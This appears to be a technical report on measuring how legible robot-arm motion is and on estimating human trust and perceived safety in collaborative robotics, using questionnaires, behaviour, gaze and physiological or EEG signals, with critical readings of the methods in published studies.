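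Both systems also take the goal as an input, so it is available for scoring. A policy that works from camera images and a spoken instruction may not expose a goal. The human baseline still works, as it does for any motion, because it needs only a recording that stops partway and people who will guess. Once the reach is over, software can also treat the bin the gripper entered as the true goal and compute legibility, which is good enough for comparing two versions of a policy.

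During the motion, the monitor can still calculate how the observer's belief divides among the bins. This does not show whether the leading bin is the right one, but it does show when the motion is ambiguous. If the leading bin has a probability of only 0.55 halfway through the reach, the motion is ambiguous whatever the goal turns out to be, which might be a reason to slow down or announce the bin aloud. For predictability, the monitor can use the goal implied by the worker's instruction. If there is none, it can average the likelihood of the motion over all the goals the worker might consider, which detects motion that fits none of them.

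*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) presents a method that suits robots that replan constantly. At each step, the software computes the path an ordinary planner would take from the robot's current position to each candidate goal, then compares the robot's direction of travel with each path. Because each comparison starts from the current position, a change of plan immediately changes which goal the motion resembles. The measure is coarse when goals lie close together. The straight paths to bins A and B, for example, differ by only 28 degrees, so the cosine similarity used in *Legibot* is 0.88 out of 1 for those two directions.

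They also exclude any motion outside the observer's field of view, which they assume is 120 degrees wide. At the bench, this correction may matter more than the choice of score. If the worker is bent over an assembly while the arm curves out to the right, the model gives bin B a probability of 0.96, but the worker has seen none of the motion and cannot tell which bin is the target.

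## Getting a reference measure of trust and perceived safety

Researchers can check a worker's prediction of where a robot arm will go next by watching the arm move, but its motion doesn't show how much the worker trusts it. To build software that estimates trust from gaze or movement, they therefore first have to collect reference measures of trust to use as labels, and the estimates can be no more accurate than those labels.

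Errors in workers' answers limit how well a trust estimator can score against them, and part of that limit can be calculated. Suppose a worker compares pairs of robot motions, says which of each pair inspires more trust, and later judges the same pairs again. If 82% of the answers match and errors are independent and equally likely both times, each answer is wrong about 10% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An estimator that always predicted the worker's real view would then agree with only 90% of the answers. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the answers actually reflect how pleasant the shift was, the estimator will learn to recognise pleasant shifts, and it will still score well when tested on more answers of the same kind.

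### Trust questionnaires

Most researchers use questionnaires. According to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), this is because questionnaires are cheap, easy to repeat and well documented.

The oldest trust questionnaire in common use grew out of Muir's work with operators of simulated process plants. Its few questions cover topics such as how far the operator can predict the machine, depend on it, and have faith in it in new situations. Jian and colleagues later wrote a 12-item checklist for automated systems in general, with statements about both trust and distrust. Respondents answer Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) in percentages. Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates trust in a robot's performance from moral trust, such as trust in its sincerity. Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb developed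 a shorter scale for industrial robots.

The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue hosted by George Mason University, rates how thoroughly the authors of each scale developed and tested it.

| Questionnaire | Items | Sample content | Development rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | The system is deceptive; the system is dependable | 46 |
| Schaefer | 40, or 14 in the short form | Percentage of the time the robot will be reliable, or malfunction | 31 |
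| Ullman and Malle, first version | 16 | Reliable, capable, ethical, sincere | 62 |
| Ullman and Malle, second version | 20 | Adds transparency and benevolence | 23 |
| Charalambous and colleagues | 10 | Reliability of the gripper; unease at the robot's motion | 85 |

A low rating can reflect incomplete reporting as well as a poor scale. For instance, the HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) reports that much of the development work behind Ullman and Malle's second version is in a dissertation. Schaefer's scale has more serious gaps. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) finds no definition of trust in the paper, no reported reliability and no test of which items belong together, and it finds only 11 of the 14 short-form items identified in the text.

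Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, print a 14-item version with its scoring. People answer each item in steps of 10 percentage points. The researcher subtracts the answers to the three negative items (unresponsive, has errors, malfunctions) from 100 and averages all 14. Suppose the worker at the bench answers as follows:

| Items | Answers | Sum after reversing |
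|---|---|---|
| Dependable, reliable, acts consistently | 80 each | 240 |
| Predictable | 70 | 70 |
| Meets the needs of the task, performs exactly as instructed, follows directions, functions successfully | 90 each | 360 |
| Unresponsive, has errors, malfunctions | 10 each | 270 |
| Provides feedback, provides appropriate information | 40 each | 80 |
| Communicates with people | 30 | 30 |

The total is 1,050, so the trust score is 75%. Without the last three items it would be 85%. The score is ten points lower because the arm does not talk, which has little to do with whether it will hold a part. With only the 11 items that could be identified from the database, the score would be 71%, so a builder has to record which version the workers filled in.

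In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) name the lack of standard measures that suit robots with different capabilities as one of two challenges for trust questionnaires. Ullman and Malle address this with a "does not fit" option. If a worker thinks "sincere" doesn't apply to a robot arm, they can choose that option, and the item is treated as a missing value.

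Researchers could reword the items instead, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the scale by Jian and colleagues, warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undo the validation. Researchers still do it. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) adapted both Schaefer's scale and the industrial one to a robot that works with people through dialogue. The adapted industrial scale had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, of 0.95 out of 1. This shows that people's answers to the items were consistent with each other, but not that the items still measured trust.

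According to the same study, Schaefer's scale mainly collects a considered judgement of the robot's performance, while the industrial scale is closer to what people felt during the interaction. The industrial scale is the better choice for the bench because it covers the gripper and the motion. Schaefer's percentages are still useful for comparing a worker's estimate of the error rate with the real one. Both scales rely on memory, so neither can show when during a shift the worker's trust changed.

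### Scales for perceived safety

A worker can trust a robot's gripper and still feel uneasy when the robot passes close by, so perceived safety needs its own measure. The most widely used measure is part of the 2009 Godspeed questionnaires and has only three items. People rate themselves from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. The HRI Scale Database rates Godspeed as a whole at 23.

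Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) built a more thorough alternative in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, which is rated 100 in the database. They showed 340 people videos of robots near humans, asked them 22 questions, and kept the three that best represented each of four groups of questions. People answer on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

| Group | Questions about the time with the robot | A worker after the close pass |
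|---|---|---|
| Affective states | How nervous, anxious, stressed did you feel? | 3, 3, 2 |
| Physical vulnerability | How exposed to injury were you, how severe might it have been, how likely was the robot to cause pain? | 2, 2, 1 |
| Ominousness | How menacing, threatening, intimidating was the robot? | 1, 2, 2 |
| Cognitive readiness | How alert, vigilant, cautious were you? | 5, 5, 4 |

The score is the mean of all 12 answers, here 32/12, or 2.7. Nearly half of it comes from the three questions in the last group. If the worker later stops paying attention to the arm and answers 1 to those three, the score falls to 1.75 even though nothing about the arm has improved. At a bench where inattention is one of the dangers, the four groups should be reported separately.

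Molan and colleagues then had 104 people watch three of the videos, fill in both scales and rank the robots by danger. Another 124 ranked them by safety. The new scale predicted both rankings better than Godspeed did. However, three videos are a narrow test, and people who develop a scale rarely test it as harshly as others would.

Twenty-one people also took part in an in-person test. They stood while a four-legged robot carried a screwdriver towards them and dropped it about a metre away, once walking at 0.5 m/s and once at 2 m/s. The average score rose from 2.09 to 2.37, a small but statistically significant difference.

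Scores varied between people with a standard deviation of about 1.1, but the reported test statistic implies that the change in each person's score between speeds had a standard deviation of only about 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 at the bench, a builder would need about 28 people if each experiences both speeds, or about 240 per group if each experiences only one. A workshop with a dozen operators can hope to detect only larger effects, and should compare each worker's scores with that worker's earlier ones.

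### What feeling safe depends on

Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, link perceived safety to six factors: context of use, comfort, experience and familiarity, trust, sense of control, and how predictable and transparent the robot's actions are. They drew these from the literature and their own user studies. In one study, 124 people watched videos of a robot for elderly care, and 27 left comments. Some said they would feel safer with a robot that finds lost objects than with one that reminds them to take important medicine. People also liked the scenes where the user took the initiative, which suggested that a sense of control affects perceived safety.

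The 2022 study by Akalin and colleagues tested several of the factors by deliberately making a robot worse. Twenty-seven young adults, most of whom had never seen a real robot, played a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid 120 cm tall, and answered questionnaires after each of five rounds.

| What Pepper did | Perceived safety, 1 to 5 | Sense of control, 1 to 8 | Trust, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaved normally | 3.70 | 5.30 | 86 |
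| Belittled every answer | 3.34 | 4.25 | 70 |
| Reported an error, then rolled up with an alarm sounding | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74 |
| Came close and kept demanding answers | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68 |
| Stopped responding and marked correct answers wrong | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43 |

People felt significantly less safe with the pushy robot and the failing robot than with the normal one. The odd behaviour in the third row reduced trust but did not significantly reduce perceived safety, perhaps because it was brief and did not affect the game. Predictability may matter more when the robot moving unexpectedly is an industrial arm.

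Within each person, perceived safety rose and fell with comfort (a correlation of 0.78), sense of control (0.72) and trust (0.67). These correlations probably overstate how closely the feelings are linked, because the perceived-safety questionnaire itself includes ratings of comfort, control and the robot's reliability, and so partly measures the same things. The factors are better treated as things to ask about after a low safety rating than as separate causes with known weights. The rating alone doesn't show whether the person was reacting to the close pass or to something else, such as a dropped part.

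Differences between participants were also large. Men gave an average safety rating of 3.67 and women 3.06, a gap not much smaller than the one between the normal robot and the failing one. People who scored higher on neuroticism felt less safe. A label that counts every rating below 3 as "unsafe" would therefore partly reflect participants' gender and personality.

### A slider or a choice

Workers can answer a single question on a slider between handovers, when a full questionnaire would take too long. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compared a single question with two validated questionnaires, including Ullman and Malle's, in a scenario about sorting Covid-19 patients. The single question detected changes in trust about as well as the questionnaires when there was a distinct break in trust. A dropped part is such a break, but a worker who gradually becomes inattentive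 over several months may keep giving the same number they gave the day before.

Another way is to have people compare two robot behaviours. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, chose this because absolute trust values are hard to obtain in realistic work. Each of 14 participants held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt that they believed was a hazardous chemical. Software varied the duration of the motion, its distance from the body and its height. After each new version, participants said whether it or their favourite so far promoted trust more. Sixteen pours per person gave 15 comparisons each, and the researchers used the resulting 210 labels to train classifiers.

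Comparing two versions of a robot's behaviour is quick, and nobody has to decide what "70% trust" means. But someone who distrusts both versions still has to pick one, so the choices cannot be used to tell whether trust is high or low. The choices may also reflect something other than trust. A worker may choose a slow, distant pass over a fast, close one because it is more pleasant, even if they are equally sure that both are safe. In this report's terms, that choice is a label for preference alignment. Campagna and colleagues acknowledge that the choices do not measure absolute trust directly. A builder who trains a model on them should describe its output as a predicted preference until another measure ties it to trust.

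### When ratings and acts come apart

Researchers have relied heavily on self-report to measure trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in humanlike agents, counted 46 studies that used only self-report and 7 that also used decisions or other behaviour. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% of the reviewed papers used questions the researchers had written themselves, 23.5% combined several kinds of measure, and 20.6% used validated tools. Surveys taken after an interaction miss changes in trust as they happen, and the answers may not match what people do. A 2025 systematic review of trust assessment by Campagna and Rehm supports both objections, and Campagna and colleagues repeat them.

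The home-robot experiment mentioned earlier shows the second problem. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people visit a house with a companion robot that worked either correctly or with obvious faults. Kannan, Yu and colleagues, who based their own study on it, write that the robot first showed how competent it was and then made unusual requests. According to the University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, the experiment had 40 participants, and the requests included pouring orange juice into a plant pot, throwing away unopened letters and logging into someone's password-protected laptop.

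Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made no substantial difference to whether they complied with its requests. Compliance depended more on what the robot asked for, including whether the act could be undone. But with only about 20 people in each of the two groups, the study could easily have missed a drop in compliance from 90% to 70%, which takes around 60 people per group to detect reliably.

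*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested trust with more at stake. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but for half of them it first went into the wrong room and circled there. While the participant completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot stood outside and pointed to an exit the participant had not used before, although the way they had come in was marked with an exit sign. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it go into the wrong room.

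In a small follow-up, the robot directed six people to a dark room blocked by furniture. Two tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and only two left the way they had come. Although 13 out of 13 people complying is still compatible with a true refusal rate of about 20%, these results make it hard to argue that people reliably stop depending on a robot after seeing it fail.

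Acts, like ratings, are imperfect measures of trust, because people may go along with a robot for other reasons. Of the 26 people who followed the robot, 21 said afterwards that doing so meant they trusted it, and 5 said it did not. Someone in a smoky corridor may follow a robot because nothing else is offering directions. Visitors to a university's robot house may pour juice on a plant because they assume the university has approved it. Several of Akalin and colleagues' participants said they were at ease because an experimenter could step in. At the bench, a worker may take parts without checking because the production target leaves no time. An act is good evidence of trust only when the person had an acceptable alternative.

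More recent work with conversational robots still depends on the older questionnaires, but *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* interprets its ratings alongside behaviour because both of its scales are retrospective. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend collecting ratings and behavioural data in the same sessions, and repeating the sessions, because first impressions depend heavily on appearance and novelty, and novelty takes weeks to wear off.

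### A procedure for the bench

Suppose the arm makes 300 handovers per shift, and the worker can test the grip with a quick tug before taking a part. Skipping the tug saves a second or two but risks a dropped part. Because the choice is small, repeated and left to the worker, it is a good measure of reliance, as long as the production target allows time for the tug.

Time is the main limit on how many questions people can be asked. In the quiz study, participants spent only three or four minutes with the robot before each set of roughly 30 items, which took them about four minutes to answer, or 8 seconds per item. At that rate, two questions after every handover would take up 80 minutes of the shift.

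| Measure | When | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial trust scale (10 items) and Perceived Danger scale (12 items) | End of the first shift, after a week, then monthly | About 3 minutes each time |
| Two sliders: willingness to take the next part without a tug, and unease since the last question | Ten randomly chosen tray changes per shift | Under 3 minutes per shift |
| Reason for an override: surprised, too close, doubted the arm, other | At the next pause, with one tap | A few seconds |
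| Tugs, overrides and pulling back | Every handover | None |

Tray changes are a good time to show the sliders because the arm is still and the worker's hands are free. Picking tray changes at random stops workers from preparing an answer, and also captures uneventful periods, which a system that asks only after incidents would miss. If pressing stop always brings up a form, people may press it less, so workers should be able to ignore the override question without getting a reminder.

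The first slider may change the behaviour it is meant to explain, because asking about the tug reminds workers to tug. To check this, the builder can leave the sliders out of one shift in five. If workers tug at 12% of parts on those shifts and 20% on the others, the questions are altering the work and should come less often. Workers also need to know that supervisors will not see individual answers, or they will have a reason to report whatever confidence the company seems to want.

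Comparisons between two motions are best done in a separate session when the arm is installed. For each pair, the worker is asked which motion they would rather work beside and after which one they would more readily skip the tug. If the answers differ, the first is a label for preference and the second for trust. Repeating a fifth of the pairs measures how consistent the answers are, which is needed to calculate the highest accuracy any estimator could reach.

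The builder should store the slider answers and the tug record as separate labels. A worker might rate their willingness to skip the tug at 40 out of 100 and then skip it for 57 of the next 60 parts. Averaging the two would give a fairly high trust score and hide the disagreement. That worker doubts the gripper but relies on it anyway, so the builder should next find out whether the reason is habit or the production target.

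## Inferring trust from movement, gaze and bodily signals

The sliders at the bench produce ten trust ratings in a shift of 300 handovers. To estimate trust between ratings, a monitor needs a continuous signal, such as the worker's movement, gaze, or heart, skin, muscle or brain activity. The slider ratings and the record of tugs then serve as labels for checking the estimate.

### The candidate signals

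"Delay" in the table is how long the software must collect data before it can produce a value. For the face, heart, skin, muscles and brain, the delays follow the time windows that published studies used. The other delays are rough estimates. EEG (electroencephalography) records electrical activity from the scalp.

| Signal | Sensor | Delay | Main confound | Works for a bystander who wears nothing |
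|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance kept | Depth camera or laser scanner | Under a second | The layout limits where people can stand | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Depth camera | Under a second | Moving away to fetch something | Yes |
| Freezing | Depth camera | A second or two | Waiting for a part | Yes |
| Gaze on the robot | Eye-tracking glasses, or a camera for head direction | A few seconds | The task may require looking there | Head direction only |
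| Reaction time | Button or camera | One reach | Skill, tiredness, habit | No, a bystander has no step to perform |
| Speed matching | Motion-capture suit or camera | One reach | The robot's own speed setting | No, for the same reason |
| Facial expression | Camera facing the person | About 10 s | Talking, concentration, camera angle | Yes, if the face is in view |
| Heart activity | Chest electrodes or wristband | 3 to 60 s | Effort, heat | No |
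| Skin conductance | Finger or wrist electrodes | 3 to 60 s | Heat, effort, loose electrodes | No |
| Muscle activity | Electrodes on the shoulder | 0.2 s | Lifting, posture | No |
| EEG | Electrode cap | 0.4 to 45 s | Blinks, face and jaw movement | No |

The signals that work for bystanders are also hard to interpret. Campagna and colleagues cite studies in which people moved more when a robot made them uneasy, and another in which they froze until the robot had finished. A monitor that treats only pulling back as a sign of unease would miss a worker who freezes. Head direction is a poor substitute for gaze, since a worker can glance at the gripper without turning their head.

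Facial expressions have been poor predictors of perceived safety so far. In the quiz study with the Pepper robot, Akalin and colleagues tried to predict whether a participant's rating of perceived safety was above or below that person's own average. They were right 56% to 57% of the time using facial expressions, and 70% to 79% using a wristband that measured heart and skin signals. They conclude that bodily signals are more promising, but the comparison favours the wristband. The camera filmed from a corner, and the facial data came in separate 10-second blocks. The wristband data came in 60-second windows that advanced by one second, which the researchers then averaged in groups of ten. Successive samples therefore shared about 86% of their raw data. If the quarter of the data used for testing was chosen at random, most test samples overlapped heavily with a training sample that had the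 same label. The wristband also gave unusable recordings for 11 of the 27 participants.

### Why arousal is ambiguous

Heart rate and skin conductance track arousal, the body's general readiness for action. Both can rise when a worker lifts a heavy tray, works in a hot hall, is frightened, or finds a new machine interesting.

In the quiz study, average heart rate was highest in the first round, when the robot behaved normally and people felt safest, and it fell as the session went on. A monitor that treated a fast pulse as a sign of fear would therefore have ranked the first round as the worst. Akalin and colleagues suggest that heart rate fell because the novelty was wearing off.

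Experience also changes what the signals mean. *Pick the Right Co-Worker* (2022) compared assembly work with a human helper, with a robot, and with a robot that made its actions more transparent. Skin conductance rose with the robot for both novices and experts. The novices' trust scores fell from 34.5 to 24.5 when the robot replaced the human, but the experts' scores did not fall significantly. A monitor trained on the novices' skin conductance would wrongly indicate that the experts had lost trust.

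When the arm rarely frightens the worker, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose it frightens the worker in 6 of the 300 handovers, and skin conductance jumps in 5 of those. If lifting, heat or conversation makes it jump in 10% of the other 294, the monitor records about 34 jumps, and only 5 come from fright. A log of tray lifts would account for some of the other 29, but the arm has no record of heat or conversation.

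Low arousal is also hard to interpret, because a worker who rightly relies on the gripper and one who has stopped noticing its failures may both be calm. These signals are therefore of little use for detecting overtrust.

### Movement and gaze in the pouring study

Campagna and colleagues used movement, head direction and the robot's own motion instead of bodily signals. Their 14 participants each made 15 comparisons between the robot's latest pouring motion and their favourite so far. The robot took 5 to 10 seconds to bring its beaker over, kept 0.52 to 0.65 m from the participant's body, and poured at a height of 0.26 to 0.40 m. Participants wore a motion-capture suit, and a button under their own beaker recorded when they lifted it.

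Reaction time $\Delta t$ is the gap between the robot's start $t_R$ and the person's start $t_H$, divided by the duration $\tau$ of the robot's motion. Speed matching $\sigma$ compares the speeds of hand and gripper, after rescaling each so that its slowest observed value is 0 and its fastest is 1:

$$\Delta t = \frac{|t_H - t_R|}{\tau}, \qquad \sigma = 1 - |\hat v_{hand} - \hat v_{robot}|$$

If the worker at the bench starts reaching 0.9 s into a 3-second motion, $\Delta t$ is 0.3. If the hand is at 50% of its speed range and the gripper at 80%, $\sigma$ is 0.7. $\sigma$ reaches its maximum of 1 when neither the worker nor the arm is moving, so freezing can look like good coordination.

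Attention depends on the angle between the direction of the head, tilted by ten degrees to approximate gaze, and the direction of the target. The software scores the horizontal and vertical angles separately and multiplies the two scores. Each score is 1 up to an inner angle $\alpha_{min}$, 0 beyond an outer angle $\alpha_{max}$, and in between

$$\lambda(\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \cos\left(\pi\,\frac{|\alpha| - \alpha_{min}}{\alpha_{max} - \alpha_{min}}\right)\right], \qquad \alpha_{min},\,\alpha_{max} = \arctan\frac{(1 \mp 0.4)\,r}{d}$$

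where $r$ is the radius of the target area and $d$ its distance. The published formula has a minus sign before the cosine, which would make the score drop to 0 at the inner angle and climb back to 1 at the outer one. A builder should use the plus sign. With a radius of 0.15 m and the gripper 0.8 m away, the two angles are 6.4 and 14.7 degrees. A worker whose head points 10 degrees to one side of the gripper, at the right height, scores 0.61.

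The researchers also measured how far the head moved from its starting position, along with the jerk and curvature of the robot's path, which they label predictability and legibility. They averaged each indicator over a pour and subtracted the average for the person's favourite motion. Classifiers then used these differences to predict which of the two motions the person chose.

Attention to the gripper correlated with attention to the task at 0.65, so the researchers dropped the gripper measure. The two are hard to tell apart when the robot pours into a beaker that the person is holding. At a workbench, the assembly and the robot arm are in different places, which limits what a robot builder can learn from this study about a worker who no longer looks up from the assembly at the arm.

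The best classifier combined the votes of three others. Its accuracy was 84.07% and its AUC was 0.90, which means it would rank a random example of one choice above a random example of the other 90% of the time. The researchers computed SHAP values, which estimate how much each input raises or lowers a prediction. Reaction time had the largest average effect (0.197), followed by attention to the task (0.183).

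Participants tended to choose the new motion when they had paid less attention to the task, matched the robot's speed more closely, or moved their heads more. They tended to reject it when their reaction time had fallen or risen a lot. Smoother motion and gentler curves brought no consistent gain. Campagna and colleagues suggest people may have preferred quick, direct movements and found the smoother ones slow.

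### How much of the 84% comes from people

The 210 real comparisons were too few for stable training, so Campagna and colleagues generated 630 synthetic ones. They drew each indicator separately from a bell curve with the mean and variance of the real data, then gave each synthetic point the majority label of its five nearest real neighbours. They then balanced the two classes with the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), which adds points, normally by interpolating between existing neighbours. The paper describes these steps as dataset preparation, before the split into 80% training and 20% test data.

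If the steps ran in that order, information leaked from the training data into the test. The labels of the 630 synthetic points come from a rule based on nearby real points, many of which were in the training set. A classifier can learn that rule without learning anything about people. If the participants had stated their preferences at random, the synthetic labels would still have followed the rule, and the classifier would still have scored above chance on them. The interpolated points also leak information more directly, because they can lie very close to points on the other side of the train-test split.

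At most a quarter of the test data was real, so the overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the classifier did on real data. If it was right on 90% of the synthetic points, it was right on only about 66% of the real ones. If it was right on 95% of the synthetic points, it was right on about 51% of the real ones, which is no better than guessing. Campagna and colleagues don't report accuracy for the real comparisons alone.

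They also give none for people who were not in the training data. The data were split by comparison, so the same person's choices could appear in both the training and test data, and successive comparisons often included the same favourite.

Even a clean accuracy figure would need a suitable baseline. If the software had picked new motions at random and each person had ranked them consistently, people would have kept their favourite in about 84% of the 15 comparisons, because the newest of $n$ motions is the best with probability $1/n$. Always predicting "keeps the favourite" would then be right 84% of the time without any sensors. The real share was probably lower, because the software searched for better motions. This baseline doesn't explain the published score, since the researchers had balanced the classes, but it would matter to anyone who ran the classifier on a real sequence of choices.

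The strongest indicator, reaction time, also depends on the robot's speed, because it is divided by the duration of the robot's motion, which the experiment deliberately varied. Someone who always starts one second after the robot scores 0.2 in a 5-second motion and 0.1 in a 10-second one. Speed matching includes the robot's speed too. The classifier may therefore have learned which robot speed people liked without using their behaviour. A builder can check for this by training a second classifier on the robot's settings alone and testing whether the one with human indicators outperforms it.

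The directions of the effects are somewhat more credible than the accuracy, because the researchers found similar but less distinct trends without the synthetic data. The labels are preferences between motions, as the previous section explained, so even perfect accuracy would not show that the classifier measures trust.

### Heart, skin and muscle signals

In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring trust itself. Thirty people took turns with a robot arm to stack ten blocks and answered Muir's trust questionnaire after each block. Chest electrodes recorded heart activity, and other sensors recorded skin conductance and the activity of the trapezius muscles, which run from the neck to the shoulders. Participants did the task three times, watching the blocks directly in the easy version, through cameras in the medium version, and through cameras with the picture inverted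 in the hard version.

The researchers added a measure of how well the joint work was going. For each block $k$ above the bottom layer, a camera measured how far it sat off-centre, and the software multiplied this by the layer number to get $S_k$. The risk of collapse after $n$ blocks is then

$$F_n = S_n + 0.8\,S_{n-1} + 0.8^2\,S_{n-2} + \dots$$

so recent blocks count most. The model uses these values to decide which parts of the bodily signals to weight most heavily.

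| Input | Accuracy, three trust levels |
|---|---|
| Muscle activity | 70.4% |
| State of the tower | 73.1% |
| Heart activity | 77.1% |
| Skin conductance | 77.3% |
| All bodily signals | 78.5% |
| All bodily signals and the state of the tower | 81.1% |

With seven trust levels, the full model reached 74.3%. It did badly at the top of the scale, where overtrust would be found, and confused level 7 with level 6 in 39% of cases.

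Much of this result came from the camera that watched the blocks. It reached 73.1% on its own, without body contact, and all the electrodes together added 8 percentage points. The equivalent at the bench would be a count of recent drops and delays, and any worn sensor should have to outperform that count.

The experiment also cannot separate trust from mental effort. People's reported trust and their workload were both lowest in the easy version and highest in the hard one. A model that had learned only to recognise the strain of working with an inverted picture would therefore get many of the trust levels right. Guo and colleagues do not report whether the model can distinguish high trust from low within a single version of the task, which would settle this.

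They also don't say how they split the data into training and test sets, which could greatly affect the results. Each questionnaire answer served as the label for all the signals since the previous block, so each person supplied at most 30 labels, however many windows the signals were cut into. The 3-second heart and skin windows ended at the same moments as the muscle windows, which advanced by about 0.1 s, so successive windows shared about 96% of their heart and skin data. A random split would put near-copies with identical labels in both sets. The F1 score of 75.9% is lower than the accuracy, which suggests that some trust levels were more common than others. If so, always guessing the most common level would be right more than a third of the time.

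*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) cites a lower accuracy of 68% for trust estimates from heart rate and heart rate variability. It concludes that no single signal is fully reliable and recommends combining several.

### Brain signals

In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) had ten students supervise a simulated robot arm that placed coloured cubes on a rack, in a scenario set aboard the International Space Station. The arm placed cubes correctly either 90% or 30% of the time. Participants moved a slider between 0 and 1 whenever their trust changed, and each made between 66 and 281 reports in an hour.

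A cap with 62 electrodes recorded participants' brain activity. Bales and colleagues compared two ways of summarising it: the strength of the signal in each region, and how closely signals from different regions were synchronised. They built separate models for each person and tested them on a random 10% of that person's reports. The synchrony measures usually gave smaller errors. They reduced error by 1% to 5% for the participant with the smallest improvement, and by 55% to 67% for the one with the largest.

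That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the improvement came from comparison with a model that had failed. The reported differences imply that this participant's signal-strength model had a typical error of about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas always answering 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The synchrony model reduced the error to about 0.26.

Overfitting is the likely cause. Each model used 30 inputs chosen from 170, and the model for the participant with 66 reports was trained on only about 59 of those reports. The researchers appear to have chosen the inputs before setting the test reports aside, which would let the test data influence the model. Some participants also moved the slider back and forth before settling on a value, so a random split could divide reports made moments apart between the training and test sets.

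The sensor would also be hard to use at a real bench. Every electrode needed conductive gel, and blinks disturbed the signal so much that Bales and colleagues discarded everything below 9.5 Hz, including frequencies that other researchers have linked to attention and workload. Removing the blinks was reasonable because people may blink differently when they stop to report their trust, and a model could then learn to detect blinks rather than trust.

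### People the model has never met

A monitor will sometimes be used on a new employee or a visitor, so its accuracy on people who were not in its training data matters more than any figure given so far. Studies of trust have only partly measured this accuracy.

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used one of the widest sets of sensors. Twelve people checked the work of a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data, and rated their trust every 45 seconds. The researchers recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, EEG, blood oxygen in the brain, and mouse clicks. Their model explained 83% of the variation in trust in the data used to build it, and 64% in trials left out of that data.

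Those held-out trials came from the same people on the same days as the training trials. The model could also use 25 facts about each person's background, and with only 12 people, a few such facts are enough to identify someone. It could then predict that a habitually trusting person would be trusting again, but this would not help it predict a new person's trust. Another candidate input was each person's own answer after each trial about how much they had relied on the system. Rindfuss and colleagues leave testing on new people to future work.

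*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar satellite task and trained a separate model for each of ten people. On held-out trials from the same person, predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with reported trust, compared with 0.36 for a model that ignored how trust develops over time. A correlation of 0.60 accounts for about a third of the variation in reported trust, and reaching it took four sessions of data from each person.

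None of these trust studies reports how far accuracy falls for new people, but comparisons between shared and personal models give some indication. In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (2018), which combined EEG with skin conductance, accuracy was 71.22% with the same set of features for everyone and 78.55% with features chosen for each person. Both figures came from classifiers trained separately for each participant, so even 71.22% is probably too high for a new person. *Functional Brain States Measure Mentor-Trainee Trust during Robot-Assisted Surgery* cites an EEG study of how satisfied people were with a humanoid robot's movements, in which a general classifier reached 79.2% and personal ones 80.2% to 94.7%.

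Researchers have run the stricter test on reactions that are easier to define than trust. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used three public datasets and left out each participant in turn. In two datasets, the task was to detect whether the person had noticed a robot's error. In the third, it was to predict whether the human or the robot would act next. The scores below are AUC in percent, where 50 is guessing.

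| What the model had to detect | Without EEG | EEG alone | Both | Cases where adding EEG did not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot selects the wrong target | 71.8 | 77.4 | 83.0 | 31% |
| Robot makes a visible error | 49.3 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 29% |
| Who acts next | 85.9 | 61.4 | 86.7 | 44% |

Brain responses to a robot's error therefore carry over to new people to a useful extent. The scores probably overstate how well trust could be inferred, because an error response follows a definite event within a fraction of a second, whereas trust builds up over many handovers. The scores also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 11 points for the first dataset when the model used both sources.

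EEG added almost nothing where other sensors already worked well. The gain in predicting who acts next was not statistically significant. Yu and colleagues also tested their method on people handing objects to a robot, where gaze and hand-movement data were available. Their software used EEG in only 18 of 880 cases, and accuracy did not change. This is a good reason not to use an EEG cap at the bench, where a camera can follow the worker's hands.

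### The same behaviour with opposite meanings

A new person may also show trust in the opposite way to the people in the training data. Campagna and colleagues examined two participants separately. Participant 14, like most people in the study, tended to choose the new motion after paying less attention to the task, but Participant 6 tended to choose it after paying more. Both reacted faster with the motions they chose, although in the pooled data a faster reaction was associated with not choosing the new motion.

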